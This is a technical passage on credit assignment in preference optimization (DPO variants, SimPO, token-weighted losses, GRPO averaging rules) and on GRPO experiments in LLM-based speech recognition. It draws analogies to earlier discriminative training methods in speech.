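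With more usual settings, the likelihood term is much stronger than DPO's push on the chosen output. DPO's push starts at $\beta/2$, or 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$, and then shrinks, while a likelihood term with $\alpha = 1$ pushes with a constant strength of 1. In the three-output model, $\theta$ would stop at about 0.075 and the preference would have almost no effect. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Rethinking DPO*. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the likelihood term drove the probability of the chosen outputs towards one and moved the model far from the reference model.

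Speech recipes weighted the likelihood term more cautiously, with a weight as low as 0.01 in Prabhavalkar and colleagues' MWER training. The term's effect also depends heavily on whether an implementation sums or averages over tokens. Averaging over a 200-token response would reduce a gradient coefficient of 1 to 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial coefficient.

When the chosen output's log probability falls below its value under the reference model, DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty proportional to the drop inside the sigmoid. This resembles a smoothing prior centred on the existing recogniser, except that it penalises only decreases. In the three-output model, the penalty's weight determines whether $\theta$ stops growing. With a weight of 1, $\theta$ never stops, but with a weight of 2 it stops at 0.83, where the chosen output has a probability of 0.27.

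Cho and colleagues limit the rejected output instead. They point out that the DPO loss can approach its minimum by sending the rejected output's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Their Bounded-DPO replaces that probability in the loss with the mixture

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x),$$

which cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting value. With one pair and a steadily falling loss, the chosen output then keeps at least the same fraction of its own starting probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three-output model stops at $\theta = 0.69$ and the chosen output keeps 0.29, close to the result with an equally weighted likelihood term.

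Weakening the push on the rejected output most closely resembles the H-criterion, which weakened the denominator. But a denominator that contains every competitor needs only a small adjustment. In the three-output model, $\theta$ grows without limit even when the push on the rejected output is halved, because the loss still omits the third output.

Cho and colleagues compared the remedies on IFEval and GSM8K:

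| Training | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scores best in every column, but each figure comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 instructions, so the highest and lowest scores for the larger model differ by only about ten instructions.

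Im and colleagues obtained much worse results with the two older remedies. They attribute displacement to the missing normaliser, and their N-DPO penalises any change in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected outputs. In the three-output model, holding that total constant would return $\theta$ to 0, as a full denominator does. For real responses they use an average probability per token, so the constraint is only approximate. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

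| Training | Mistral-7B win rate | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate | Mistral-7B tests | Llama-3.1-8B tests | OLMo-7B tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |

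Preventing displacement is evidently not enough to improve win rates. DPOP protected the models' general abilities but removed DPO's gain in win rate. The likelihood term cut Llama's win rate to less than a quarter of its starting value. One likely reason is that the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from other models and may be worse than what Llama already writes, so fine-tuning on them lowers its win rate. That explanation is less convincing for OLMo, which started from a very low win rate. Giving the term too much weight could explain the results for both models.

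The analogy with smoothing is weakest here, because a chosen output is not always worth making more probable, as a correct transcript is. I-smoothing also adjusted the balance between the likelihood and discriminative objectives for each Gaussian according to its data, while most likelihood terms in preference optimization apply one $\alpha$ to every pair and parameter. For the refusal prompts, where the problem lay in the pairs, Razin and colleagues found that a likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals, but that filtering out pairs with similar responses raised refusals further.

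### Wrong preference labels

Preference labels are also less reliable than transcripts. Berger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people agree less when they rank two translations than when they rate each on a five-point scale. Their corrected translations avoid much of the problem because the editor writes the better output instead of choosing between two.

Two variants of DPO assume that a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed. cDPO trains on each pair both as labelled and reversed, with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. rDPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, then rescales, so that random errors cancel on average. If $z$ is the scaled relative lead of the output labelled as chosen, the push is $\sigma(-z)$ under DPO, $\sigma(-z) - \varepsilon$ under cDPO and $\sigma(-z) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO. The table compares them with the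 sigmoid loss of MCE for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, omitting the factor $\beta$.

| Loss | Model contradicts the label (z = −5) | No lead (z = 0) | Model agrees (z = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| rDPO | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Sigmoid (MCE) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

MCE ignores outliers, but neither cDPO nor rDPO does. cDPO mainly prevents overconfidence, since it starts to reduce the preferred response's lead once that lead exceeds 2.2. rDPO applies a larger gradient than DPO to every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on most labels being correct. *ROPO* (2024) shows that rDPO's guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ exactly equals the true error rate, and that cDPO has no such guarantee.

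The sigmoid loss needs no estimate of the error rate. Its values for a label and for the reversed label always sum to one, so if a random share $\eta$ of labels is wrong, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-z) + \eta\,\sigma(z) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(-z).$$

For any $\eta$ below one half, the model that minimises this loss also minimises the loss with perfect labels. The argument assumes that labelling errors are random, but annotators probably make more of them on close pairs.

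Experiments so far give the MCE argument little support. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), with some labels flipped, rDPO's implied rewards approached the best possible ones much faster than DPO's or cDPO's did, and rDPO gives contradicted labels the most weight of the three. However, the comparison did not include a sigmoid loss, and rDPO was designed for random flips.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of error for each preference pair. At a probability of one half, the pair has no effect on training, and above that the direction of the update can reverse. When the estimate and the model's confidence strongly disagree, the pair's weight is close to zero. Similarly, Manohar and colleagues' criterion for untranscribed speech does not push the model toward either of two equally probable transcripts. Both methods use the model's current predictions to determine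 how much the data affects training, so either can leave a confident mistake uncorrected.

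## Language-model experiments on token and sequence credit

An output's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so DPO gives every token of the chosen output the same upward weight and every token of the rejected output the same downward weight. If the two outputs begin with the same words, the weights on those words cancel exactly. If a phrase occurs in both outputs after they diverge, DPO pushes its probability up in the chosen output's context and down in the rejected output's context.

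### Correct steps in a wrong answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed of a train that travels at 60 km/h for two hours and then at 80 km/h for three. The rejected answer calculates the two distances, 120 km and 240 km, adds them to get 360 km, and then wrongly averages the two speeds to get 70 km/h. The chosen answer starts from the total time of five hours and ends with the correct 72 km/h. If each of the four steps in the rejected answer has 20 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, all 80 tokens start with a weight of −0.05, so three-quarters of the downward weight falls on correct steps.

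Equal weights do not produce equal changes, though. The push on a token's score, the number that the network converts into a probability, is the token's weight times one minus its probability. If the model gives "360" a probability of 0.99 after "120 + 240 =", the push on it is a fiftieth of the push on an equally weighted token with a probability of 0.5. Other pairs also help to correct the mistake. If the step that computes 120 km occurs in 90% of chosen answers and 80% of rejected ones, its average push is upward. The wrong averaging step occurs almost only in rejected answers, so its average push is downward. This correction requires many answers to similar problems, but a preference dataset often has only one pair per prompt.

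A lattice separates the good and bad parts of an utterance because it also contains combinations that mix them. Suppose a prompt contains two unrelated questions, and the chosen output answers both well while the rejected one answers both badly. The good answer has a scaled relative lead of 2 on the first question and −2 on the second. As separate pairs, the questions would get DPO weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so training would concentrate on the second. When they are joined into one pair, the leads sum to zero and both questions get a weight of 0.5. If the denominator also contained the two mixed outputs, each with one good answer and one bad, the weights would return to 0.12 and 0.88.

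### Long outputs and length normalisation

Summed log probabilities also depend heavily on length. A chosen output of 300 tokens with an average log probability of −1.0 has a total of −300, while a rejected output of 100 tokens with an average of −1.2 has a total of −120. The chosen output is more probable per token, but its total is lower by 180. In DPO the reference model removes this initial gap, but later changes still add up over tokens. If training raises every token's log probability by 0.02 in both outputs, the chosen output gains 6 and the rejected one 2. The margin between them then grows by 4 in favor of the chosen output, although the model has not learned to tell good wording from bad.

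Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, therefore replace the sum with an average:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin. In the example, the chosen output now leads by 0.2 before scaling by $\beta$. They argue that a loss on sums forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the longer output is preferred, and that an average is closer to the score that guides generation.

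The experiments tested each part of the loss on two versions of Mistral-7B. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, base | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, base | Arena-Hard, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 21.0% |
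| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% | 9.4% | 16.3% |

Without length normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between an output's length and its average log probability was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's reference model seems to provide some of the same effect as normalisation. However, the correlation is a poor predictor of response length, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's.

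Removing the division by length also makes the scores hundreds of times larger, so the sigmoid saturates on most pairs unless $\beta$ is reduced to match. A fairer comparison is with CPO, a loss on summed log probabilities that has no reference model and adds a likelihood term. After Meng and colleagues tuned it separately, CPO reached 9.8% and 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2, well below SimPO without a margin. Comparing two hinge losses gives weaker evidence for normalisation. RRHF divides by length and SLiC-HF does not, yet their scores differed by about a point or less on three of the four models and by 4.4 points on the fourth.

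Later comparisons do not reproduce SimPO's lead over DPO. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, prompts and labelling method, but SimPO trailed DPO by 1.9 points. Tuning could easily explain the reversal, since changing DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its win rate from 34.8% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the methods' average scores differed by less than a point on all four models.

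Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also has weaknesses. Padding a 100-token output that averages −1.2 with 50 predictable tokens at −0.2 raises its average to −0.87 without improving it. Averaging also multiplies each token's weight by $1/|y|$, as the form of the gradient in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows. A false claim in a 300-token answer therefore gets a third of the weight it would get in a 100-token answer.

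Dividing by length weakens the push on each word of a long output. Povey and Woodland objected that MCE scales poorly to long sentences for a similar reason, but the effect of division is milder. If every correct word has a posterior of 0.9, the MCE push on a word in a 40-word sentence is a fortieth of that in a five-word sentence, whereas division by length makes it an eighth. DPO doesn't divide by length, so all its tokens start with the same weight however long the output is. But its lead is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow faster on long outputs, and the weights of their tokens then shrink sooner.

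### The token-level reading of DPO

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO can learn which tokens matter even though its labels cover whole outputs. They treat each token as a separate decision. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text with that token added, and $V(s)$ the value of $s$, which is roughly the reward the best model can still expect from there, allowing for the KL penalty. For the best model $\pi^*$,

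$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The left side is one token's share of the reward implied by DPO, and the right side is the token's immediate reward plus the change in expected future reward, or value. In the train problem, the three correct steps would leave the value roughly unchanged and the wrong averaging step would lower it sharply. When the terms are summed over an output, the changes in value cancel except for the value of the prompt. That value is the same for both outputs of a pair, so the loss is still the ordinary DPO loss.

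Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary of this post and changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model's token rewards were low on the altered words and changed little elsewhere. They call this a qualitative result that needs a larger study.

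In a second experiment, a beam search that kept five partial summaries raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary decoding. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. The improvement is consistent with token rewards that identify good partial summaries, but beam search can also help models without preference training.

The equation describes the best possible model, which DPO training may not find. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that labels on whole outputs are too sparse for training to find it in practice, and that the preference model has no term for partial outputs. *TokenRatio* (2026) adds that the problem grows with output length, because a small early error can affect everything after it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the token rewards for a prompt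 about sorting five numbers and finds that DPO's are imprecise. Single examples support both sides, but they don't show how well DPO assigns credit on average.

### Token weights

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TDPO, which measures the KL divergence between the reference model's predictions and the current model's at every position. It sums these divergences separately over the preferred and rejected outputs and puts the difference between the two sums inside the sigmoid. Despite its name, TDPO does not label or weight individual tokens. The added term mainly stops the model from drifting too far on rejected outputs, so it is closer to smoothing than to finer credit.

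On a dialogue dataset, the better of the two TDPO versions scored 67.3% on a measure of alignment, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its responses were more varied. The advantage disappeared when Zhu and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3-8B with two sets of labels. On AlpacaEval 2, TDPO's win rate was 40.7% against DPO's 41.7% with the first set, and 41.3% against 40.8% with the second.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, TGDPO, weights tokens by their rewards. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and compute its reward $\hat r$ for each token. They then train again from the original model, multiplying each token's term in the loss by $1 + \alpha\hat r$ in chosen outputs and by $1 - \alpha\hat r$ in rejected ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with a reward of −0.4 has a weight of 0.8 in a chosen output and 1.2 in a rejected one. Because 0.8 is positive, the loss still raises the token's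 probability in the chosen output, only less strongly, although Zhu and colleagues write that training progressively lowers it. MPE, by contrast, can lower the probability of a wrong word even in a transcript whose overall probability it raises.

| Model and source of labels | AlpacaEval 2: start, DPO, TGDPO | Arena-Hard: start, DPO, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 30.6%, 41.7%, 43.9% | 21.4%, 30.4%, 34.3% |
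| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 30.6%, 40.8%, 42.5% | 21.4%, 36.2%, 40.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 23.8%, 29.6%, 35.8% | 17.1%, 23.2%, 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 32.8%, 40.8%, 43.0% | 20.1%, 26.4%, 30.7% |

The step from DPO to TGDPO accounts for 14% to 52% of the total gain, usually about a quarter. In Povey and Woodland's largest experiment, the change from smoothed MMI to MPE accounted for an eighth of the total gain. A larger share for language models would make sense, because MMI on a lattice already assigns credit to individual words, which leaves less for a finer criterion to add.

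But it is unclear whether better credit produced the gain. Token rewards from a poorly tuned DPO model, whose own win rate was 34.8%, worked almost as well as those from the best one. The resulting win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 42.8% and 43.9%, and the results on Arena-Hard were identical. Either rough weights are enough, or part of the gain comes from something else, such as the second round of tuning. A run with the same weights shuffled among the tokens would distinguish between these explanations. The derivation also drops a term that differs from pair to pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that dropping it doesn't change the best model for a single pair, but over a whole dataset the term would act like a margin and change how much each pair counts.

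In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue that fixed token weights go out of date because each token's contribution changes during training. They recompute the weights from the current model, much as speech researchers recompute the posteriors on an old lattice. They also use a small extra network to reduce the weight of unreliable tokens. Their largest gains over DPO were 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard.

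In speech, finer credit needed smoothing, and unsmoothed MPE overfitted worse than MMI. In the one comparable language-model experiment, however, the method with token-level credit, TGDPO, did best. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, TGDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed at 43.9%, while DPO's fell back to its starting value of 30.7% and SimPO's fell to 4.6%. But TGDPO's loss levelled off much sooner, after as few as 50 steps with a large $\alpha$, so the models had not all trained for the same time. SimPO's drop does fit the speech pattern, because its loss contains neither a reference model nor a likelihood term.

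### Pairs of single steps

Researchers can also change the data. In step-level methods such as Step-DPO, the prompt includes the correct steps so far, and the chosen and rejected outputs are alternative next steps. For the train problem, the prompt would end with the total of 360 km, the chosen step would divide it by five hours, and the rejected step would average the speeds. Because the correct steps are context, the loss doesn't lower their probability. Fu, He and Deng did much the same for speech with pairs of transcripts that differed in one phone.

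Liu and colleagues describe several ways to find the steps. Some methods use a language model to generate correct and incorrect steps. Others search a tree of possible solutions and pair selected branches with unselected ones. D²PO uses no step labels and instead gives earlier tokens more weight. Liu and colleagues warn that step boundaries may require subject-specific rules, and that optimising each step separately can make the whole answer worse. Pairing nearly identical steps is also risky, because Razin and colleagues found that pairs of very similar outputs caused the largest falls in the chosen output's probability.

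It is still unclear how much the unit itself matters. Liu and colleagues' benchmark comparison covers only losses on whole outputs, and the token-weighting experiments change the training procedure as well as the unit. A proper test would train versions of one model on the same answers, with labels for tokens, steps or whole outputs, and tune each version separately. Until then, Lambert's view that the algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data is a reasonable default, though a loss on raw summed probabilities did badly in SimPO's tests.

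### The averaging dispute in GRPO

In GRPO, every token of an output shares one advantage, which measures the output's reward relative to its group. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the rule for averaging the loss therefore determines how much a long output counts. GRPO averages over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs. DAPO, a 2025 variant, averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO, also from 2025, divides by a constant that does not depend on the output's length.

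Suppose a group has one correct output of 100 tokens, with an advantage of +1, and one wrong output of 400 tokens, with an advantage of −1. Dr. GRPO's constant is 1,000 tokens here.

| Rule | Weight per correct-output token | Weight per wrong-output token | Total for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.005 | −0.00125 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| DAPO | +0.002 | −0.002 | +0.2 and −0.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.0005 | −0.0005 | +0.05 and −0.2 |

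GRPO gives every output the same total weight, so each token counts four times as much as a token in an output four times as long. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. Outputs should therefore get shorter when the model is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong. The paper describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong outputs contribute about equally to each update.

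The averaging method can matter more on particular tasks. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images, so a more complete list is a longer output. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. GRPO's averaging gave the tokens in those lists more weight, which taught the model to report fewer objects. The developers switched to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to prevent this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in the line of code for averaging, where one drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones.

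*Balanced Aggregation* also criticises DAPO's rule, because wrong outputs dominate the update whenever they are longer than correct ones. However, the exact policy gradient also gives long outputs more weight, because it is a sum over tokens. Dr. GRPO preserves that sum up to a constant, while DAPO's divisor varies with the output lengths in each batch and GRPO divides each output's terms by that output's length. If the aim is to maximise expected reward, Dr. GRPO's rule is the closest of the three to the exact gradient, although a few very long outputs can make its updates noisy.

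GRPO weights and clips each token separately, by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole output, based on the output's total likelihood. If the probability of one token in a 100-token output has changed too much, GRPO can drop that token and keep the other 99, while GSPO keeps or drops all 100. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GSPO clips a much larger proportion of tokens than GRPO and has a stronger length bias. Dropping whole outputs may upset the balance between correct and wrong outputs that limits length bias in GRPO.

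Under all of these rules, the correct steps in a wrong answer get the same negative advantage as the mistake. The rules determine how much each output counts, much as the choice between phones and frames in speech recognition determines how much a long sound counts.

### Credit without a correct transcript

To treat the steps differently, a program has to estimate how each one changes the chance of success. Suppose the model would solve the train problem 70% of the time after the third step, but only 5% after the wrong fourth step. The fourth step's credit is the change, −0.65. A value function is a network that predicts these chances from the partial output.

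*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) makes such predictions much more accurate by also giving the network other outputs for the same prompt, together with their rewards. These outputs show what earns a high reward and how the current model tends to reason. They play a role similar to the other paths in a lattice, but the network has to estimate how they relate to the step in question, whereas the calculation on a lattice is exact.

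The lattice calculation needs an accuracy for every arc, and speech recognition can provide one because the correct transcript aligns with every part of a hypothesis. The alignment used to compute word error rate already identifies the wrong words, and since the transcript and hypothesis cover the same audio, their timing allows the same comparison for phones and frames. But aligning the two answers about the train would mark correct steps as errors, because the chosen answer begins with the time and the rejected one begins with the distances.

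Some language data come close to a speech transcript in showing where an output is wrong. Berger and colleagues' corrected translations show which words the editor changed, and PRM800K, one of the datasets in Liu and colleagues' survey, contains 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical reasoning. An unconvincing essay, however, may have no single wrong step to label, and a better essay on the same subject may not match it sentence by sentence.

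## Preference and reinforcement methods tested on speech recognition

Many recent speech recognisers contain a large language model. An encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, a small projection network converts these into inputs for the language model, and the language model generates the transcript as if the audio were part of its prompt. Researchers can therefore test DPO and GRPO on a task with a known correct answer, and count errors without a reward model or a judge.

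### Three rewards and two model sizes

Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, built two such recognisers at Amazon, with language models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on about 88,000 hours of transcribed speech in several languages, then ran up to 5,000 steps of GRPO on the same data. They tried three rewards: the negative WER, the negative number of errors, and exact match, which is 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 for any other. Exact match measures errors by sentence, as MCE does, while the other two measure them by word, as MWER does.

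The table gives word error rates. AMI, a set of recorded meetings, was absent from the training data.

| Training | People's Speech | Multilingual LibriSpeech | VoxPopuli | AMI, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, fine-tuning only | 23.5% | 5.48% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| 2B, GRPO, WER | 21.5% | 5.49% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| 2B, GRPO, number of errors | 21.5% | 5.64% | 9.5% | 22.8% |
| 2B, GRPO, exact match | 22.3% | 5.62% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
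| 2B, GRPO, WER, no KL penalty | 21.3% | 5.59% | 9.2% | – |
| 8B, fine-tuning only | 25.5% | 4.87% | 9.7% | 100.3% |
| 8B, GRPO, WER | 21.4% | 4.95% | 9.0% | 22.2% |
| 8B, GRPO, exact match | 22.5% | 4.87% | 9.3% | – |

GRPO changed almost nothing on the Multilingual LibriSpeech audiobooks, helped moderately on the two harder sets, and greatly improved results on AMI. Exact match did worse than WER as a reward on People's Speech, probably because few samples of difficult recordings are perfect, and a group without a perfect sample gives no training signal.

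The first two rewards, WER and the raw error count, should have produced the same model. An utterance's WER is its error count divided by a fixed number of words, and that number cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Shivakumar and colleagues expected the raw count to concentrate training on the worst transcripts, but it cannot do so under their published formula. The 2.8-point gap between the two rewards on AMI is therefore probably random variation between runs, unless some other setting differed. Differences of a tenth of a point on LibriSpeech mean very little.

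Removing the KL penalty made little difference either. The test covered only the smaller model, in a short run with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so long runs may still need the penalty. Increasing the group size from 6 to 10 samples had no significant effect, which fits the earlier finding that MWER needs only about four hypotheses.

Another experiment adapted the 2B model to AMI's own training data. Fine-tuning reached word error rates of 19.2% on headset recordings and 44.3% on recordings from a distant microphone, while GRPO reached 15.6% and 32.0%. Both methods made the model worse on the other corpora. GRPO did less damage than fine-tuning in English, French and Spanish, but more in German and Italian.

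### Removing invented words

Nearly all of the 8B model's improvement on AMI came from a drop in insertions, from 82.0 to 4.6 per hundred words. Substitutions fell from 7.7 to 6.0, and deletions rose from 10.5 to 11.6. The fine-tuned model often kept producing text after the speech had ended, or produced text unrelated to the audio.

A WER reward strongly penalizes runaway transcripts. Suppose four sampled transcripts contain 0, 0, 1 and 60 errors. After GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +0.59, +0.59, +0.55 and −1.73. The transcript with one error is reinforced almost as strongly as the perfect ones, so training does little to correct ordinary mistakes until the runaway transcripts disappear.

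In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller recogniser, built on a 1-billion-parameter language model. Bank calls are hard to collect for privacy reasons, so the team generated 54 hours of synthetic speech from the transcripts of real calls. Fine-tuning on this speech gave a WER of 36.7% on real calls, including 24.8 points of insertions. GRPO alone gave 22.1%, including 8.4 points of insertions, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO gave 20.2%.

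After the last correct token, the fine-tuned model kept assigning high probabilities to the tokens that followed, while the GRPO model's probabilities dropped sharply. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to flaws in the artificial audio, which fine-tuning forces the model to match with the right words. The difference may also have a simpler cause. GRPO, like MWER, trains the model on its own outputs, and so trains it to stop after its own mistakes.

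A simple reward was enough. With 25 hours of artificial speech and 1 hour of real speech, the WER reward, which already penalises every extra word, gave a WER of 16.8%. Adding a penalty for the wrong length raised it to 17.4%.

### Noisy transcripts as rewards

The experiments above used correct transcripts. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) kept the same recogniser and the 54 hours of real bank calls, but replaced the human transcripts with the output of other recognisers. They used these automatic transcripts either as targets for supervised fine-tuning or only to compute the WER reward in GRPO. Before this training, the model had a WER of 66.4% on the calls.

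| Source of transcripts | Errors in transcripts | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Whisper Small | 17.2% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 17.4% |
| Whisper Large-v3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 11.1% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| Human transcribers | – | 10.3% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

GRPO with the worst transcripts beat fine-tuning with the best Whisper transcripts. With human transcripts, GRPO alone was slightly worse than fine-tuning, and the usual order of fine-tuning followed by GRPO was best. On calls about healthcare and insurance, GRPO was again clearly better than fine-tuning with automatic transcripts and about 0.3 points worse with human ones.

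GRPO can reinforce an error in the label only if the model samples that error. Suppose a caller says "please check my balance" and the automatic transcript has "valance". The model samples "please check my balance" twice, "please check me balance" once and "check my balance" once. The samples have 1, 1, 2 and 2 errors against the faulty label, and would have 0, 0, 1 and 1 against the true words. The faulty label adds one error to every sample, and subtracting the mean removes it, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases.

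If the last sample is "please check my valance" instead, the error counts against the label become 1, 1, 2 and 0. The wrong transcript now has an advantage of +1.41, and the two correct ones have zero.

The protection therefore depends on $p$, the probability that the model writes the wrong word by itself. Fine-tuning pushes that word's score up by $1-p$. Suppose the samples in a GRPO group differ only in this word, and a fraction $f$ of them contain it. The push is then $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which has to be averaged over the groups the model might sample. For groups of four, the size Kumar and colleagues used, this gives:

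| Probability of the wrong word | Fine-tuning | GRPO, groups of four | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

MPE protects against implausible transcripts in the same way, because it weights each transcript by its posterior. GRPO's protection is weaker in large groups because dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates from rare samples larger. By this calculation, noisy labels are a reason to use small groups or omit the division, though Kumar and colleagues tested neither.

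The measurements fit this account. Before GRPO, a wrong word from the label appeared in 10% to 30% of the samples, but after fine-tuning it appeared in more than 95%. Fine-tuning first did harm because it made the rewards within a group almost identical, which left GRPO little difference to learn from.

GRPO gives only limited protection against errors in the labels. Fine-tuned models copied almost every wrong word. GRPO copied 27% of them in transcripts with eleven or more errors, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, but 68% in transcripts with a single error. Isolated errors probably often occur where the audio is unclear, so the model is likely to make the same mistake as the recogniser that wrote the label.

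The comparison also did not control for learning rate, which was five times as high for fine-tuning as for GRPO. Both ran for five passes. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have copied fewer errors, but that would be unlikely to close the 18-point gap.

With Whisper Tiny's transcripts, fine-tuning kept 61% of its gain over the starting model and GRPO kept 94%. This is the opposite of what Wang, Gales and Woodland found in 2007, when automatic transcripts preserved less of the gain from extra data under MPE than under maximum likelihood.

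One likely reason is that the automatic transcripts in 2007 came from the researchers' own recogniser, so the model being trained tended to make the same mistakes as the transcripts. Kumar and colleagues always used transcripts from a different model. Likelihood training was also a stronger baseline in 2007, because a Gaussian averages over many frames and, unlike a large network, cannot memorise individual transcripts. If the first reason is right, GRPO should lose much of its advantage when a model trains on its own transcripts.

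### When no sample is any good

GRPO worked even with a starting WER of 66.4%, because the right words still appeared in many samples. It failed when Kumar and colleagues tried it on Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian. The model could transcribe only English, and it rendered speech in these languages as English-like syllables in Latin letters. Every sample had a WER above 100%, so GRPO only reinforced whichever one looked most like the target language.

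Brief fine-tuning on the automatic transcripts taught the model to write the script, and GRPO then lowered the character error rate in all four languages, including from 58.8% to 49.9% in Vietnamese and from 24.3% to 22.9% in Hindi. Like GRPO here, MWER training has to start from a model that already works.

Even for a working model, random training data may contain few useful differences. In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, Gao, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) ran GRPO with a WER reward on 20,000 randomly chosen utterances. The WER fell only from 10.25% to 10.17% on short recordings, and rose from 6.35% to 6.63% on long ones. The rates fell to 9.71% and 6.03% when they added long recordings, recordings on which different recognisers disagreed, and speech with names or technical terms, along with rewards for keywords and penalties for invented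 text. This last run changed both the data and the rewards and used four times as many utterances, so it does not show which change mattered most.

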